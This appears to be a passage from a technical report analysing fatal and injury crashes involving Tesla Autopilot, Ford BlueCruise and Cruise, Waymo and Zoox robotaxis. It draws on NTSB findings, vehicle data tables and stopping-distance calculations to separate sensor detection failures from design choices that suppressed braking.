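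A footnote in NHTSA's report comes closest to explaining why neither sensor prompted the car to brake. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target in the EyeQ3's dataset, and the radar was designed to detect vehicles moving along the road in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing the road at right angles has almost no speed along the car's line of travel, so the car closes on it at about the same rate as on a bridge or a road sign. Software that discounts echoes from bridges and signs to avoid needless braking may also discount the trailer. This is an inference from basic physics, since neither agency published the radar's measurements.

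### The bright sky

In its first public statement on the crash, in the summer of 2016, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky.

The statement may be true, but nobody can confirm it or rule it out without images from the crash. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem, so the sun is unlikely to have blinded the camera. A white trailer can still be hard to pick out against a pale sky.

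The crash can also be explained without the company's statement about the bright sky. Poor contrast could have stopped the camera from reporting the truck, and under the agreement rule that would have been enough to prevent emergency braking. But a bright sky does not affect radar, and NHTSA's test cars failed to respond to crossing vehicles even with no white trailer in front of them. The inquiry's evidence suggests that the same crash might well have happened with a dark trailer against a dark treeline. The statement is best read as the company's hypothesis about one contributing condition.

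### What the vision system detected at Delray Beach

For the second crash, the NTSB relied on Tesla's analysis. The agency wrote that, according to Tesla, the vision system failed to "consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat" while it was crossing in front of the car (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Tesla, Drivers, Regulators All to Blame for Fatal Crash, Says Safety Board*, 2020). Tesla also told investigators that the car's collision warning and emergency braking were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed.

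"Consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck at least some of the time, but the NTSB's sentence does not specify how often or how long before impact. "Object or threat" covers two different failures, and the sentence does not specify which occurred. The software may have had no stable detection of the truck, or it may have detected the truck without classifying it as a threat. Engadget's *NTSB criticizes Tesla Autopilot design in Model 3 crash report* (2020) reported only the second failure, saying that Autopilot did not treat the truck as a threat because Tesla had designed it for highways without crossing traffic.

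### Unrecognised, or not required to brake

After the preliminary findings on Delray Beach, David Friedman of Consumer Reports said in *As NTSB Again Links Death to Autopilot, Tesla Must Act Now* that Autopilot either could not see the broad side of an 18-wheeler or could not react safely to it. The records suggest that both were true, though in slightly different ways in each crash.

There are three possible explanations for the lack of braking. The software may never have recognised the truck, it may have recognised it only intermittently, or its designers may never have required it to brake for crossing vehicles.

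The Williston data support a complete failure to recognise the truck and show no sign of intermittent detection. Tesla, NHTSA and the NTSB agree that the system had no requirement to brake for crossing traffic. But the Model S had another rule that could have applied. With cruise control on, it could brake for an object in its path that the camera could not classify as a vehicle, as long as both the camera and the radar detected it. A trailer across the lane is such an object, so the car could have braked under this rule if both sensors had detected the trailer. The missing requirement therefore does not fully explain the crash, and the failure to detect the truck also mattered.

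At Delray Beach, the evidence suggests that the software recognized the truck intermittently and lacked the same requirement. A complete failure to detect the truck fits poorly with the word "consistently", but only the underlying data could rule it out. It is also unclear how the interruptions affected tracking. At Tempe, each change of label erased the pedestrian's tracking history. Tesla's software may have lost the truck's motion in a similar way, or it may have kept the motion and had no rule for acting on it.

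The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An engineer who blames recognition will collect more pictures of trailers from the side. That might have helped at Williston, where the car could brake for an unclassified obstacle. At Delray Beach, if Tesla's account of its emergency braking is right, a car trained on better pictures, with no other change, could have tracked the truck steadily and still driven into it. Someone also had to specify that the car must brake for crossing vehicles, and accept the extra false alarms this might bring.

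Tesla had an interest in how people understood the Delray Beach crash when it gave its two explanations. Saying that a feature was never designed for a situation puts the responsibility on the driver. NHTSA's track tests independently support that claim about the 2016 system, but the public account of Delray Beach relies much more on Tesla's word.

### What changed in three years

Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership in 2016, and from that October Tesla built cars with eight cameras and its own vision software. These cars still had a forward radar, which Tesla dropped from later models. The Model 3 at Delray Beach therefore probably shared little perception software with the Model S at Williston.

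Tesla had also updated the older cars. Its version 8 software, released in September 2016, warned drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel and locked out Autosteer after repeated warnings. NHTSA noted that the same release improved emergency braking. Tesla announced at the time that the system would rely more on radar, which could prompt braking even if the camera had not first recognised the object. The Trucker reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had changed its system after the 2016 crash.

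The earlier warnings could not have helped Banner, because he had switched on Autosteer only ten seconds before the crash. On the highways Tesla preferred for Autopilot, version 8 gave its first warning after two or three minutes of hands-off driving at speeds above 45 mph.

Tesla still did not require emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic, and it still let drivers use Autopilot where such traffic was common. In 2016, the software had classed US-27A as a "preferred roadway", on which it allowed speeds of up to 90 mph. The highway had a median, but also intersections and private driveways. The five-mile stretch of US 441 where Banner crashed had about 34 intersections and private driveways.

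Tesla warned drivers in writing that Autosteer was designed for highways with "no cross-traffic", and Banner had to accept this notice before using it for the first time. The NTSB wanted the software to enforce that limit, and recommended this to Tesla and five other carmakers in September 2017. Two years later, Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla had never responded. Tesla eventually told the NTSB that limits on the operational design domain did not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to find a way of verifying such limits, but NHTSA replied that it had no plans to develop one.

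NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, an overview of its cases, says the sequence at Delray Beach "closely resembles" the one at Williston. The two crashes probably did not share a software fault, since the cameras and the code were different and the second system seems to have picked up the truck at least intermittently. They did share a combination of design decisions. Tesla allowed the car to steer itself at highway speed on a road with crossing traffic, did not require it to brake for that traffic, and relied on the driver to do so. Investigators had publicly described this combination after Williston exposed it, but it remained when Tesla changed the hardware.

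Two crashes prove little about how often Autopilot hits trucks, since drivers had used the system for more than a billion miles by 2019, by Tesla's count. But showing that the failure recurred requires only evidence that the same known gap was there both times, not a crash rate.

The NTSB included this gap in its findings on both crashes. In each case, it named the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention as the probable cause, and found that Autopilot's design contributed. For Delray Beach, it also cited Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system and NHTSA's failure to develop a method of checking such limits.

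### A later crash, a recall and the courts

On July 19, 2023, a Model Y travelling at 70 mph went under a tractor-trailer that had pulled out of a truck stop on US 29 in Opal, Virginia, Law & Crime reported. The Tesla's driver, Pablo Teodoro III, died. The sheriff's office confirmed from the car's data that Autopilot was on. Newsday counted it as the third death since 2016 in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran under a crossing tractor-trailer. NHTSA sent investigators. Knowing that Autopilot was on is not enough to tell whether the car failed to recognise the truck, as at Williston, or recognised it but did not respond in time.

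The recall of more than two million Teslas that December addressed Autopilot's controls against misuse, which NHTSA had found insufficient in some circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision. The recall did not require the cars to brake for crossing traffic. NHTSA then opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

Banner's family sued Tesla, and the trial judge allowed them to claim punitive damages, partly because Tesla had not changed its technology despite knowing the risk of cross-traffic accidents and had not confined Autopilot to limited-access highways. An appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025. Its opinion, *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (Kuntz, 2025), held that Tesla could not be liable for failing to provide technology that it had not advertised and that did not exist. The court was applying a very strict test for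 punitive damages, which required negligence comparable to manslaughter. It did not decide whether the car was defective.

Its point about missing technology also addresses only part of the complaint. Even if reliable braking for crossing trucks was not yet possible in 2019, Tesla could have limited Autopilot by type of road. The NTSB had noted in 2017 that Tesla's cars already used GPS and map data to identify the kind of road they were on.

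The family and Tesla then settled on confidential terms, and no jury ruled on the Delray Beach system. Transport Topics' *Tesla Settles Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway* reports that a court filing disclosed the settlement on July 7, 2025. That year, a jury found against Tesla over another 2019 Autopilot crash in Florida, which involved no crossing truck; the car failed to stop at a T-intersection. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that Tesla oversold what Autopilot could do. Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025) puts the total award at $329 million. In February 2026 the judge refused to set the verdict aside, leaving $43 million in compensatory and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions*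 (2026).

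## Stationary vehicles at highway speed: the Ford BlueCruise crashes and earlier Tesla ones

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es drove into stationary cars at over 70 mph without braking. The crashes happened eight days apart and killed three people. Both Fords were running BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 driver-assistance system, in hands-free mode. The rear of a stopped car should be an easier target for such a system than the side of a crossing truck, because carmakers designed automatic emergency braking mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and safety organisations test it against stopped cars. The NTSB's 2026 report on the crashes describes a rule that prevented the cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles at high speed. It also includes sensor data from the second crash, in which the stopped car appears less than half a second before impact.

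### San Antonio and Philadelphia

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, where the limit was 70 mph. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Police found the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so they may well have been on before it. Another driver estimated that she had changed lanes to avoid the Honda at least five seconds before the Ford reached it, so her car was not blocking the Ford's view at the last moment. The crash killed the Honda's driver.

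The Philadelphia crash was more complicated. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, a Mach-E was following a right-hand curve on Interstate 95 at 71 to 72 mph, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around them, and its driver lost control and hit the barriers farther on. The Ford stayed in the left lane and struck the Elantra, killing the Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the Elantra. The NTSB calculated a sight line of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis may have blocked the view for part of that time.

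Both Ford drivers were distracted, and the one in Philadelphia had also been drinking. Emergency braking was switched on in both cars, but the software never requested it.

### The 65 mph rule

BlueCruise controlled the car's speed through adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. The collision warning and emergency braking functions followed separate rules.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for a stationary vehicle when travelling above 65 mph, even if it had detected the vehicle. A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never registered it as moving. The rule therefore applied to a car that was already stopped when the sensors first detected it, but not to one that braked to a halt in front of the Ford. A driver used to the car slowing behind braking traffic would have little reason to suspect this exception, and the owner's manual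 did not mention it. The manual warned only in general terms that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system.

Ford told the NTSB that it made this choice to limit false alarms from signs and bridges. It added that the software is more likely to select the wrong target at long range, which is where a fast-moving car has to make the selection.

Rough geometry supports this. A cruise control that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 140 metres to stop from 65 mph and 186 metres from 74.7 mph. At 186 metres, half the width of a 12-foot lane spans about half a degree. An error of that size in an object's measured direction, or in the software's estimate of how the road curves, can make an object at the edge of the lane appear to be in the middle.

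The rule is defensible for a cruise control whose driver is watching the road. It is harder to defend for BlueCruise, which Ford allowed to run hands-free at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, the car steered itself and held its speed, but its cruise control would not slow for a vehicle that had been stationary all along. Both crashes happened in this range, where only the driver and the emergency functions could have slowed the car.

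According to the manual, those functions could detect moving and stationary vehicles up to the Ford's maximum speed, with no cut-off at 65 mph, although detection might be limited at night if a vehicle had no tail lights. They could detect pedestrians and cyclists only up to 50 mph, so Ford did not intend the car to brake at 71 mph for the man standing beside the Elantra. To decide whether to brake for a vehicle, the software combined radar and camera data and gave the detection a confidence level from 0 to 5. Emergency braking required a 5, but the warning had no fixed threshold.

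### What the Philadelphia car recorded

The BlueCruise module in the Philadelphia car stored data every 0.2 seconds, starting two seconds before impact. The table shows what it recorded about the vehicle ahead from combined radar and camera data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle reported | Distance ahead | Sideways position | Confidence (0 to 5) | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
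| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving | 71 m | 4.65 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving | 71 m | 5.05 m to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | – | – | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary | 15 m | 0.45 m to the left | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary | 8 m | 0.75 m to the left | 0 | None |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary | 0 m | 0.95 m to the left | 0 | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had by then reached the centre lane. The NTSB calculated that the Ford was about 64 metres from the Elantra two seconds before impact, so the Genesis, at 71 metres, was already slightly beyond the Elantra. The system was still reporting a moving car, while the closer, stopped car did not appear in the data. Distance alone cannot explain why the stopped car was missing, and an obstructed view probably cannot either, because the Genesis was no longer between the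 Ford and the Elantra.

The Ford tracked several objects at once, but the module recorded only the one that the software had selected as the vehicle ahead. "None" in the gap from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds therefore does not prove that the sensors received nothing. The radar may have picked up an echo from the Elantra that the software rejected as a sign or a bridge.

At 0.4 seconds, the data finally show a stationary vehicle in the Elantra's position. The NTSB thinks this detection most likely came from the radar, because the camera system did not detect a threat at any point in the recording. The camera was not blocked, according to its status data. An image it saved one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet ahead in the left lane and what appears to be a person next to it. Investigators could make this out even though the saved copy was only 120 by 160 pixels. The camera had captured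 the hazard, but the software that interpreted the image failed to recognize it.

The confidence level stayed at 0 throughout. It was also 0 for the Genesis, which the system was evidently tracking, so a 0 does not mean the system detected nothing. The NTSB interprets the 0 as low confidence that the stationary car was a threat, but the public data do not show how the software calculated the level or how close it came to rising.

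The software requested a warning at some point in the last 0.2 seconds. The module did not record whether the car actually gave it.

### Too late to brake

The formula from the first section gives the deadline that the system missed. At 71 mph (31.7 metres per second), with braking at 7 m/s² and no delays, the Ford had to start braking 2.3 seconds before impact. The NTSB's more generous assumptions, 1 g of braking and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up, give

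$$t_{\text{last}} = \frac{31.7}{2 \times 9.8} + 0.2 \approx 1.8 \text{ seconds}$$

The stationary car appeared in the data 1.4 seconds after even that later deadline. If the Ford had braked at 1 g from the instant it detected the Elantra, it would still have hit the car at about 62 mph, or about 67 mph if the braking force had taken 0.2 seconds to build up. The warning could not have helped either. In a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked away from the road took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard.

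The recording begins at about the last moment when braking could have prevented the crash. The Ford had 64 metres left and, braking at 1 g, could have stopped in about 58 metres, including the distance travelled while braking force built up. Braking at 7 m/s², it would have hit the Elantra at about 24 mph. To stop with any margin, the system would have needed to recognise the Elantra earlier, when the Genesis may still have been in the way. The NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

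The San Antonio crash involved no such obstruction. Under the same generous assumptions, the system could have responded usefully as late as 1.9 seconds before impact, and the Honda had been in the line of sight for 12 seconds. Ford's module reports vehicles only within 150 metres, but that still left the system 4.5 seconds. This crash is the better case for judging the sensors, but the module in that car did not record it.

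Based on the Mach-E's results in track tests, the NTSB concluded that if the Philadelphia car had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The crash data alone suggest a smaller benefit. If the system had again reported the Elantra only 13 to 15 metres away, the Ford would still have hit it at 30 to 35 mph, even with 1 g of braking. Driving more slowly would have helped more by giving the sensors extra time to recognise the Elantra. It would also have kept the Ford below the speed at which its cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles.

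### Failed detection and deliberate suppression

A car can hit a stopped vehicle because it fails to detect the vehicle or because its designers programmed it not to respond, and the Ford crashes involved both problems.

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at these speeds, however well the sensors detected them. This part of the explanation comes from Ford's description of the design, so it doesn't depend on the missing San Antonio data.

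Ford designed emergency braking, however, to respond to stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach. In Philadelphia, the camera software did not recognise the Elantra as a hazard, which was a failure of perception. The radar's role is less clear. If it received no usable echo until 0.4 seconds before impact, the sensor failed too. But if it had been receiving an echo from 60 metres away and the software discarded it because the camera did not confirm it, suppression caused most of the delay. Only the radar's raw measurements could show which happened, and the NTSB's report does not include them.

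In Philadelphia, improving the camera software would have mattered more than removing Ford's 65 mph rule. If Ford had only removed the rule, the car's cruise control would apparently have had no vehicle to slow for until 0.4 seconds before impact, whereas better software might have let emergency braking act in time even with the rule in place. In San Antonio, removing the rule may have mattered more, because the cruise control might have had several seconds to slow the car if the sensors were tracking the Honda.

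The NTSB named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing cause only in the San Antonio crash, although the direct evidence of late detection comes from Philadelphia. In the Philadelphia crash, the agency put more weight on speed. It cited the driver for going about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford for allowing BlueCruise to run without the car's speed-limiting cruise function.

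The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, one on driver monitoring and the other to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise operation and restrict speeding. Neither includes dropping the 65 mph rule. The agency also wants federal guidelines that set maximum speeds for automation according to what the whole system can do. Limiting speed makes sense because a lower speed helps whether the problem is a weak detector or a suppression rule. But Ford's speed limiter allowed drivers to set a speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so it would have permitted 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone, right at the edge of the range in which the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles.

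### How much to expect of the technology

Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems based on radar and a camera to detect a stationary target with enough confidence to brake in such conditions. It listed high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles among the difficulties. Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) quotes the company as calling BlueCruise a "convenience feature" that followed industry standards. Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had it.

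The NTSB largely agreed about the technical limits, judging that both crashes were probably beyond the system's capabilities. The Mach-E had done well in emergency braking tests with stopped cars, but the American tests used speeds of up to 25 mph and the European ones up to about 50 mph. The agency did not test such systems at highway speed itself, so its judgement draws on Ford's statement and the lack of test results at those speeds. It also noted that the manual gave drivers a more optimistic impression of the system.

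A federal rule issued in May 2024 suggests that regulators expect more. From September 2029, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 will require most new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds of up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds of up to about 90 mph, emergency braking must at least activate. The NTSB says these requirements address the circumstances of both Ford crashes, but this overstates what the rule requires. Above 62 mph, it does not specify how much speed the car must lose. As the NTSB describes the rule, a car that started braking 0.4 seconds before impact in Philadelphia could have complied and still hit the Elantra at over 60 mph.

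The NTSB calculates that if a car traveling at 74 mph began braking at the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph, it would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph, a much better outcome. But this assumes that the software brakes as readily at the higher speed, and Ford's cruise control did not.

Even if Ford is right about the limits of its sensors, that does not justify hands-free driving at 80 mph. If a company does not expect its car to brake for a stopped vehicle at night, it has good reason to set a lower maximum speed.

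### Culver City and Mountain View

An earlier Tesla crash shows that a car can fail to detect a stationary vehicle in time even at much lower speed and in daylight. On January 22, 2018, a Model S on Autopilot was following another vehicle at about 21 mph in a carpool lane in Culver City, California. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), the vehicle in front changed lanes three to four seconds before impact. The cruise control no longer detected a vehicle to follow, so it accelerated the Tesla towards the set speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and sounded a warning, but emergency braking did not activate. The car hit the truck at 31 mph, and nobody was hurt.

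The Tesla covered roughly 6.6 metres after detecting the truck. If it had stayed at its earlier speed of 21 mph instead of accelerating, it would have needed about 6.3 metres to stop at 7 m/s², so on paper, immediate braking could just have prevented the collision. The cruise control treated the absence of a detected vehicle as a clear road, although it had just stopped detecting the vehicle it was following.

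Based on the public record, late detection is a more likely explanation for the Culver City crash than a rule like Ford's. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when a vehicle ahead moved out of the way, but this car was going much slower than that. As at Williston, emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree, and a fire truck parked at an angle may well have had an unusual enough shape to delay its classification. The camera's data were unavailable, so it is impossible to tell which sensor was late.

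The crash in Mountain View, California, two months later began with a steering error. A Model X on Autopilot on US-101 moved left into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. It hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the steering error to system limitations and cites the driver's distraction, probably by a phone game. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that another car had badly damaged the attenuator 11 days earlier and that the state had not repaired it. The unrepaired damage made the driver's injuries worse but does not explain the steering error.

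Autopilot had therefore got the path of the road wrong before there was any obstacle to detect. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reports that the car then gave no collision warning and did not brake, which was the second failure. A crash cushion isn't a vehicle, so this failure somewhat resembles the Florida crashes with crossing trucks, where the car met an obstacle that its emergency braking was not designed for. Tesla later improved how its software recognised faded lane markings and added a collision warning and avoidance function called "Driveable Space". The name suggests that it checks whether the road ahead is clear, which would not require recognising what is blocking it.

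The NTSB recommended that NHTSA extend its tests of collision avoidance systems to traffic safety hardware and other common obstacles, and repeated an earlier call for tests at high speed. NHTSA (2020) replied that it was researching both. It described research on crossing traffic, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists as new kinds of obstacle, but did not mention barriers or crash cushions.

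## Cruise and Waymo: robotaxis that misjudged objects they had detected

Cruise and Waymo equipped their driverless cars with lidar, radar and cameras. In most robotaxi failures with a published cause, the sensors detected the object, but the software then lost track of it, predicted the wrong movement, or judged that the car did not need to stop for it. An early example was Uber's test car in Tempe, which detected a pedestrian but never predicted that she would cross. The best-documented robotaxi case is the Cruise crash of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, where the software made several such errors within a few seconds.

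The consultancy Exponent used Cruise's own data in its root-cause analysis to time events around the impact to a hundredth of a second. Cruise (2024) released the analysis together with the Quinn Emanuel report. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes some of Exponent's conclusions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

### Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a Nissan Sentra were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the right-hand lane. When the light changed, both drove across Market Street towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman started to use the crosswalk against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, facing oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its hood and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Nissan's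 driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

The table combines Exponent's figures with Koopman's timeline. Times count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event | Part of the system at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | – | Lidar detects the pedestrian; the software labels and tracks her correctly | None |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | 5.5 to 13.5 | She crosses the car's lane; the software predicts that she will clear it, and accelerates | Planning, according to Koopman |
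| −4.8 | – | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them | Prediction and planning |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | As above |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | 17.6 to 19 | Her label and track come and go | Classification and tracking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; the car does not brake | Tracking |
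| −0.25 | 19.1 | The car brakes and steers right because the space ahead is occupied | None, but too late |
| 0 | 18.6 | The car hits her and registers a side impact | Collision detection, using a wrong track |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops | None |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It pulls over, dragging her about 20 feet | Collision response and map |
| 5.8 | – | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | None, but the software still has not recognised her |
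| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to rest | None |

### Before the first impact

Cruise's software predicted a path for each road user and checked whether that path would conflict with the car's own. It did this correctly for both the Nissan and the pedestrian. But it did not account for a possible collision between them, so when the Nissan hit her, the software still predicted that both would stay out of the car's lane.

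Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise protect her. The car correctly predicted that she would clear the lane, so speeding up was a planning decision and not a perception error. It still left the car less time to deal with anything unexpected.

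Cruise's software had tracked the pedestrian for over 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her, and it began to lose track of her within a second of the impact. A person tumbling over a car probably looks very little like the pedestrians in a training set, so the software's failure to keep classifying her as one is understandable. Koopman objects more to the car then driving on as though no pedestrian were nearby. Even without a reliable position for her, the software had enough information to infer that a person had just been hit a few feet away and could not have gone far.

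The car finally braked when a simpler check detected something in the road directly ahead, without needing to identify it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) on the crash describes the car as having "braked aggressively", but it had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her, and the hard braking came after contact.

### Whether the car could have stopped

According to Exponent, the car had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid her. The formula in the first section gives 0.79 seconds for a speed of 18.4 mph, braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds.

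She landed in the lane at exactly that moment. Koopman is right that an immediate response would have prevented the collision, but the software would have had no time to recognise her. To stop in time, the car realistically had to react to something that happened earlier.

The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time to avoid her, which is ample time for a computer to react. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the robotaxi's collision with her "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation.

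Exponent's comparison with human drivers is more convincing. It expects drivers to take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. A driver reacting to the Nissan's impact would have begun braking between 0.9 seconds before the second collision and 0.1 seconds after it, so only the quickest would have stopped in time.

Braking for a collision in the next lane does not require the software to predict where the victim will land, though Cruise employees called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an event. It would also cause few false alarms, because a robotaxi is rarely beside a car that hits somebody. Braking two seconds sooner, when the predicted paths first met, would be much harder to justify, because people and cars have crossing paths at every busy crosswalk and one of them nearly always gives way.

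### Why it drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software chose among several ways of stopping based on the severity, which it estimated from the kind of object and the side of the car that had been hit. Here it treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, so losing the "pedestrian" label did not change the response.

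The software misjudged where the car had hit the pedestrian because it had lost her position. It located the impact using the object's tracked position from just before the collision, but the car's own body hid most of her from the lidars, which could detect only a raised leg bent out towards the next lane. The software concluded that something had hit the car's side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but for a side impact the software chose the milder response of pulling over into the outermost lane.

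The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot as a place to stop and the car moved off to find another. This error about the car's position on the road came from the map, and Exponent does not report a fault in the positioning system. The car would probably have stayed where it was if the software had identified the impact location correctly or if the map had been correct.

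There were further signs that someone was underneath. The left-hand camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Traction control intervened 3.8 seconds after impact because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the left rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the car entered a degraded state, its mode for malfunctions. The system was responding to a wheel problem, with no indication that a person was the cause. The car stopped over the next three seconds, and might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

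Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. It also accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote assistance staff before moving. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Cruise had a reason to want its cars out of the way quickly, since stranded robotaxis had blocked traffic in San Francisco and drawn heavy criticism, but that is a weak reason to move immediately after hitting an object that the software presumes to be a vulnerable road user.

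### What Cruise changed

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles that November and updated the collision detection system. It said the car would have remained stationary with the new version. The recall did not address the lost track or the failure to account for the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian. It was also narrower than the concerns that had prompted NHTSA's investigation, which were two crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

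Cruise estimated from old driving data and simulations that its collision detection system could contribute to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, which was too few to confirm the estimate. One crash is also too little evidence to refute it.

Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA on the crash. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. It blamed poor leadership and Cruise's decision to play officials a video without pointing out what it showed.

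Zoox found a similar weakness in its robotaxis 18 months later. On May 8, 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The car then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that at very low speed the software could stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to the car. The Cruise crash also involved a loss of tracking at close range. Zoox paused its driverless service and installed new software before resuming it.

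### Wrong predictions about vehicles

The main sources for the remaining cases are recall reports, which companies write themselves and must file with NHTSA. The reports are short and contain no sensor logs. In several of Waymo's reports, the cause field is blank or marked "not reported", and the only explanation is in the description of the defect. A recall here usually means a software update that the company has already installed. The table lists the cases, including the Zoox case above, and their fixes.

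| Case | Fault | Vehicles | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, March 2023: articulated bus | Prediction | 300 | Software, two days later |
| Waymo, December 2023: towed pickup | Prediction | 444 | Software, starting nine days later |
| Waymo, May 2024: utility pole | Assumed significance | 672 | Software and map |
| Waymo, 2022 to 2024: gates and chains | Detection or response | 1,212 | Software |
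| Zoox, April 2025: car leaving a driveway | Prediction | 270 | Software |
| Zoox, May 2025: person beside the car | Tracking | 270 | Software |
| Waymo, autumn 2025: school buses | Assumed significance, after a change to prediction | 3,067 | Priority given to staying stopped |
| Waymo, April 2026: flooded road | Assumed significance | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| Waymo, spring 2026: freeway construction | Detection and priorities | 3,871 | Software and operating procedures |

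On March 23, 2023, a Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco articulated city bus, which had two sections joined by a flexible coupling and had just pulled out of a stop. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software first perceived both sections, but then the rear section swung across and hid the front one. The software predicted that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. But the bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

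The rear section was in view, so this was a failure of prediction. Cruise's software gave too much weight to its estimate for something it could no longer detect. At Tempe, the software made the opposite error, discarding a pedestrian's past positions whenever her label changed. Cruise's software made a similar error in October, when it gave too little weight to a pedestrian it had tracked until moments before. A rule to keep old tracks longer would have helped in October but not with the bus. The software also needs to become less certain about a hidden object as time passes, and to let new evidence, such as the rear of a bus slowing down, override the old estimate.

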